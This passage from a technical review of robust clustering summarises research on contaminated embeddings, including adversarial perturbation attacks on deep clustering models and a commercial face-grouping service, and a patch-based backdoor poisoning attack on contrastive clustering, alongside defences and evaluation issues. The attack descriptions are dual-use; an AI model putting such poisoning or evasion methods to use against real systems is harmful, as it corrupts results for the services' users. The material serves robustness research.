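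With this correction, several methods estimated the mean of contaminated Gaussian data about as accurately as averaging only the genuine points. Quantum entropy scoring, which scores points along many directions at once, was the most consistent. On real embeddings, Anderson and Phillips report significant improvements over the ordinary mean, but also difficulties. They tested one group at a time, so their results do not show whether a better mean would prevent two clusters from merging.

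*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) uses Huber's loss with τ = 1 to cluster tokens, the vectors a vision-language model uses to represent an image. Blur or sensor noise can push a few tokens far from their usual positions, and Huber's loss reduces their pull on the centres. The same threshold would hardly help with unit-length embeddings, because the loss for a planted vector orthogonal to a cluster is 0.91, compared with 1.00 for half the squared distance. In the earlier example of 100 tight clusters of 100 vectors each, twelve planted vectors would still be enough to merge the closest pair.

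### Attacks on deep clustering models

A deep clustering model learns its encoder and its clusters together, then gives each new input a probability of belonging to each cluster. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) attacked six such models using only the dataset and the probabilities the models returned for submitted images.

The attacker trains a generator, a neural network that adds a small perturbation to each image. Training pushes the probabilities for the altered images as far as possible from those for the originals, so it needs no true labels. The attacker also trains a second network to tell altered images from originals, which forces the generator to keep its changes inconspicuous. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. Accuracy is the share of images placed in the right class when clusters are matched to classes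 in the way that makes this share highest.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79% → 10% | 43% → 7% | 85% → 12% |
| MiCE | 83% → 44% | 44% → 20% | 62% → 43% |
| NNM | 84% → 41% | 48% → 15% | 81% → 25% |
| SCAN | 82% → 48% | 51% → 14% | 79% → 22% |
| SPICE | 92% → 36% | 54% → 15% | 94% → 16% |
| RUC | 90% → 33% | 53% → 26% | 87% → 30% |

Most altered images ended up in a few clusters. With SPICE on STL-10, the majority went into the cat cluster. Training the generator usually took a few thousand batches of 256 images, or more than half a million images for each model. Chhabra and colleagues describe this number of queries as minimal, but a commercial service might notice it.

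RUC was itself one of the two defences they tried. Its training includes adversarially altered images, and fooling it took larger perturbations, but its accuracy still collapsed. The other defence, an anomaly detector that looks for unusual learned features, found only 12% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100. A distance-based detector had little to find because the altered images largely overlapped with the originals along the main directions of variation.

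Chhabra and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. Face++ returns only cluster labels, so they trained their own model on the same collection of faces, designed perturbations against it, and submitted the altered photographs to Face++. The test used ten photographs of each of 28 people. Normalised mutual information fell from about 0.97 to 0.62, averaged over ten random selections.

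Every image was altered in both the accuracy table and the Face++ test, so trimming had no clean majority to fit and could not have helped.

Independent replications of these results are also hard to find. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) studies a related threat, in which an attacker alters images that users cluster by their embeddings. The encoders are trained so that the distance between embeddings reflects similarity. The paper reports that defences adapted from classifiers work poorly, and proposes an ensemble of encoders trained on different arrangements of the data, so that one altered image is less likely to fool them all. The ensemble was much more robust than the adapted defences on photographs of birds, cars and clothing, with little loss on clean images.

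### Poisoning a model that learns its own clusters

Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, contaminated a minority of the training images with small coloured patches and trained a contrastive clustering model on the whole collection. If a patch survives cropping and recolouring, it appears in both altered copies of an image and gives the model an easy way to match them. The model then also learns to assign images with the same patch to the same cluster.

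On ImageNet-10, which has 13,000 images in ten classes, a model trained with 10% of the data poisoned scored 88.4% on clean images, compared with 89.5% for a clean model. Its accuracy fell to 73.3% when test images carried patches associated with other classes. The clean model still scored 89.0% on patched images, so the damage came from training on the poison. Accuracy on patched images was 86.8% with 5% poison and 58.4% with 20%. Three other contrastive clustering models trained with 10% poison scored between 28.8% and 70.9% on patched images.

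The main experiments gave each class its own patch, which requires labels that the attacker is assumed not to have. The results for another dataset, STL-10, appear to contain an error. Three of the accuracies are below 10%, but the best matching of ten clusters to ten classes always scores at least 10%, because 10% is the average over all possible matchings.

To repair the model, Zhou and colleagues trained it further to imitate a clean model on a small set of clean images. Accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 images rose from 73.3% to 85.8%. The repair requires a model trained without poison, and a defender who already has a good one could use it for the clustering instead.

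### Corruption in a quarter of the images

Accidental corruption of a minority of images can also damage the clusters of clean images. In *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, Wang (2026) studied a task in which a model is given labelled images of some classes and the total number of classes, and must sort an unlabelled pool that also contains new classes. Wang corrupted a random quarter of the pool with severe blur, noise, fog or similar damage, one type at a time.

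The baseline method, SimGCD, fine-tunes a pretrained image encoder and represents each class by a vector that works much like a cluster centre. Judging by Wang's figures, accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images of new classes fell from about 83% to 48.5%. These images had not changed, so the corrupted ones must have distorted the clusters. New classes have no labelled images, which help to keep the vectors of known classes in place.

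Wang's own method, Robust-GCD, tries to identify the type of corruption and applies it to copies of labelled images. Training on these copies teaches the model where corrupted members of each class lie in the embedding space. For new classes, which have no labels, the method does the same with the images it classifies most confidently. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 51.8% to 71.6%. The defence depends on identifying the corruption accurately. On images with added noise, accuracy was 69.7% when the method trained on noisy copies and 57.8% when it trained on blurred ones.

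Robust-GCD also gives suspicious images less weight early in training and then gradually restores their weight, much as some trimming methods discard points and later reinstate those that fit. When half the pool was corrupted, this raised accuracy on new classes from 44.9% to 56.0%. All these figures come from single runs, and the images were chosen at random, so the results do not show how well the method would work against an attacker.

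### Noise in every text

Tests of text embeddings usually add noise to every input, which can have a very different effect from contaminating a minority. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves all distances unchanged, so k-means returns the same partition, but adding it to only 10% of the embeddings can create a new cluster. A faulty scanner that damages one batch of documents might also create one.

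*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) measured clustering and robustness separately for five commercial encoders. The clustering test applied complete linkage to clean text from 11 datasets, given the true number of clusters. The score was V-measure, which is 1 when the clusters match the true groups perfectly.

| Encoder | Clustering | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.483 | 0.011 |
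| text-embedding-3-large | 0.443 | 0.243 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.397 | 0.229 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.396 | 0.070 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.387 | 0.319 |

The encoder with the best clustering score has the lowest robustness score, but typing errors would not necessarily break its clusters. The robustness test compares a document with damaged copies and with a summary. Copies with missing letters or random capitals should be closer to the original than the summary is, and copies with shuffled words or sentences should be further away. An encoder that ignores word order will therefore score badly, although word order may matter little for grouping documents by topic. The paper defines the score in two ways, as the share of documents that meet all the conditions and as an average over the separate conditions.

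In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how quickly the performance of nine encoders falls as noise increases. The encoders kept 87% to 89% of their score on a sentence similarity test when each word had a 10% chance of being deleted, but only 51% to 63% when each character had a 10% chance of being replaced. The main reason is how language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but one wrong letter can break a word into several unrelated fragments.

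The study tested clustering on posts from 20 Newsgroups, using the silhouette score to measure how well separated the clusters were. When words were deleted, the encoders' relative declines in this score differed by an average of 7.6%. Tao and colleagues do not report how far the score fell or how many posts changed cluster, so the result provides little evidence about whether the posts were still grouped by topic.

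Training can make an encoder less sensitive to spelling. Tao and colleagues replaced half of the partners in contrastive training with misspelt copies of the original text. At 10% character noise, the encoder then kept 59% of its similarity score, compared with 52% after ordinary training.

### How scoring changes the verdict

The ranking of two methods can depend on which points are scored. Suppose a collection has 900 genuine embeddings in two equal groups and 100 stray ones. Method A keeps every point and puts 45 genuine points in the wrong group. Method B discards all 100 strays and 100 genuine points, and groups the other 800 correctly.

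| Scoring rule | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine points that the method kept | 855/900 = 95.0% | 800/800 = 100% |
| All genuine points, with discarded ones as errors | 855/900 = 95.0% | 800/900 = 88.9% |
| All points, with strays correct only if discarded | 855/1,000 = 85.5% | 900/1,000 = 90.0% |

B scores better under the first and third rules, and A scores better under the second. A user who needs a group for every genuine document should prefer the second rule, while one who wants clean examples of each group may prefer the first. The choice of rule can greatly change the measured error rate. Trimmed HDDC had an error rate of 7% on the handwritten digits it kept, but the rate would be about 15% if the genuine images it discarded were counted as errors.

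A similar reversal occurs in Wang's results for new classes of aircraft. SimGCD was more accurate than Robust-GCD on clean images (47.6% against 42.6%) but less accurate on the whole pool (37.6% against 40.5%), because it scored 7.5% on the corrupted images and Robust-GCD scored 33.9%. If these accuracies stayed the same at other levels of contamination, SimGCD would be more accurate on the whole pool whenever less than about 16% of it was corrupted.

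Experiments also often give a method the true number of clusters, k, which a user rarely knows. *CAESAR* (2026) found that knowing k helped on pretrained embeddings when classes were well separated, but not when they overlapped. With contamination, the number of genuine groups may be the wrong value for k. In the running example with 1% of the data at x = 20, k-means with k = 2 has an adjusted Rand index of 0 on the genuine points, while k = 3 gives an index of 1.

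Tests also often give the algorithm the true contamination share ε. Wang's method instead estimates it by comparing each image's sharpness, contrast and similar properties with those of clean images. The comparison gives each image a p-value, and the p-values of clean images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 3,750 of 10,000 images have p-values above 0.5, about 7,500 are probably clean, and the estimated contamination share is 25%. The method would miss planted images with ordinary sharpness and contrast.

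Many tests use scattered noise, which is easier to resist than a tight planted group. The next table returns to 10,000 unit-length embeddings in 100 equal clusters, with one pair of clusters at a cosine of 0.8. It shows roughly how many vectors must be added before k-means reaches a lower objective by merging that pair. The added vectors are all orthogonal to the clusters, and the scattered ones are also orthogonal to each other, as random directions in 768 dimensions nearly are.

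| Added vectors | Tight clusters | Diffuse clusters |
|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 12 | 8 |
| Scattered | 24 | 23 |

Scattered vectors can still capture a centre because each is closer to a point near the origin than to any real cluster. Trimming widens the difference between scattered vectors and those that share a direction. When trimmed k-means can discard 20 points, it removes all 18 scattered vectors, but 18 vectors in a single direction are enough to merge the two diffuse clusters. These figures again come only from comparing objective values.

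An average score can hide this damage. Merging two of the 100 clusters lowers the adjusted Rand index on the genuine points only from 1 to 0.99, although both clusters have dissolved by Hennig's definition. Reporting the worst-preserved cluster alongside the average would reveal the loss.
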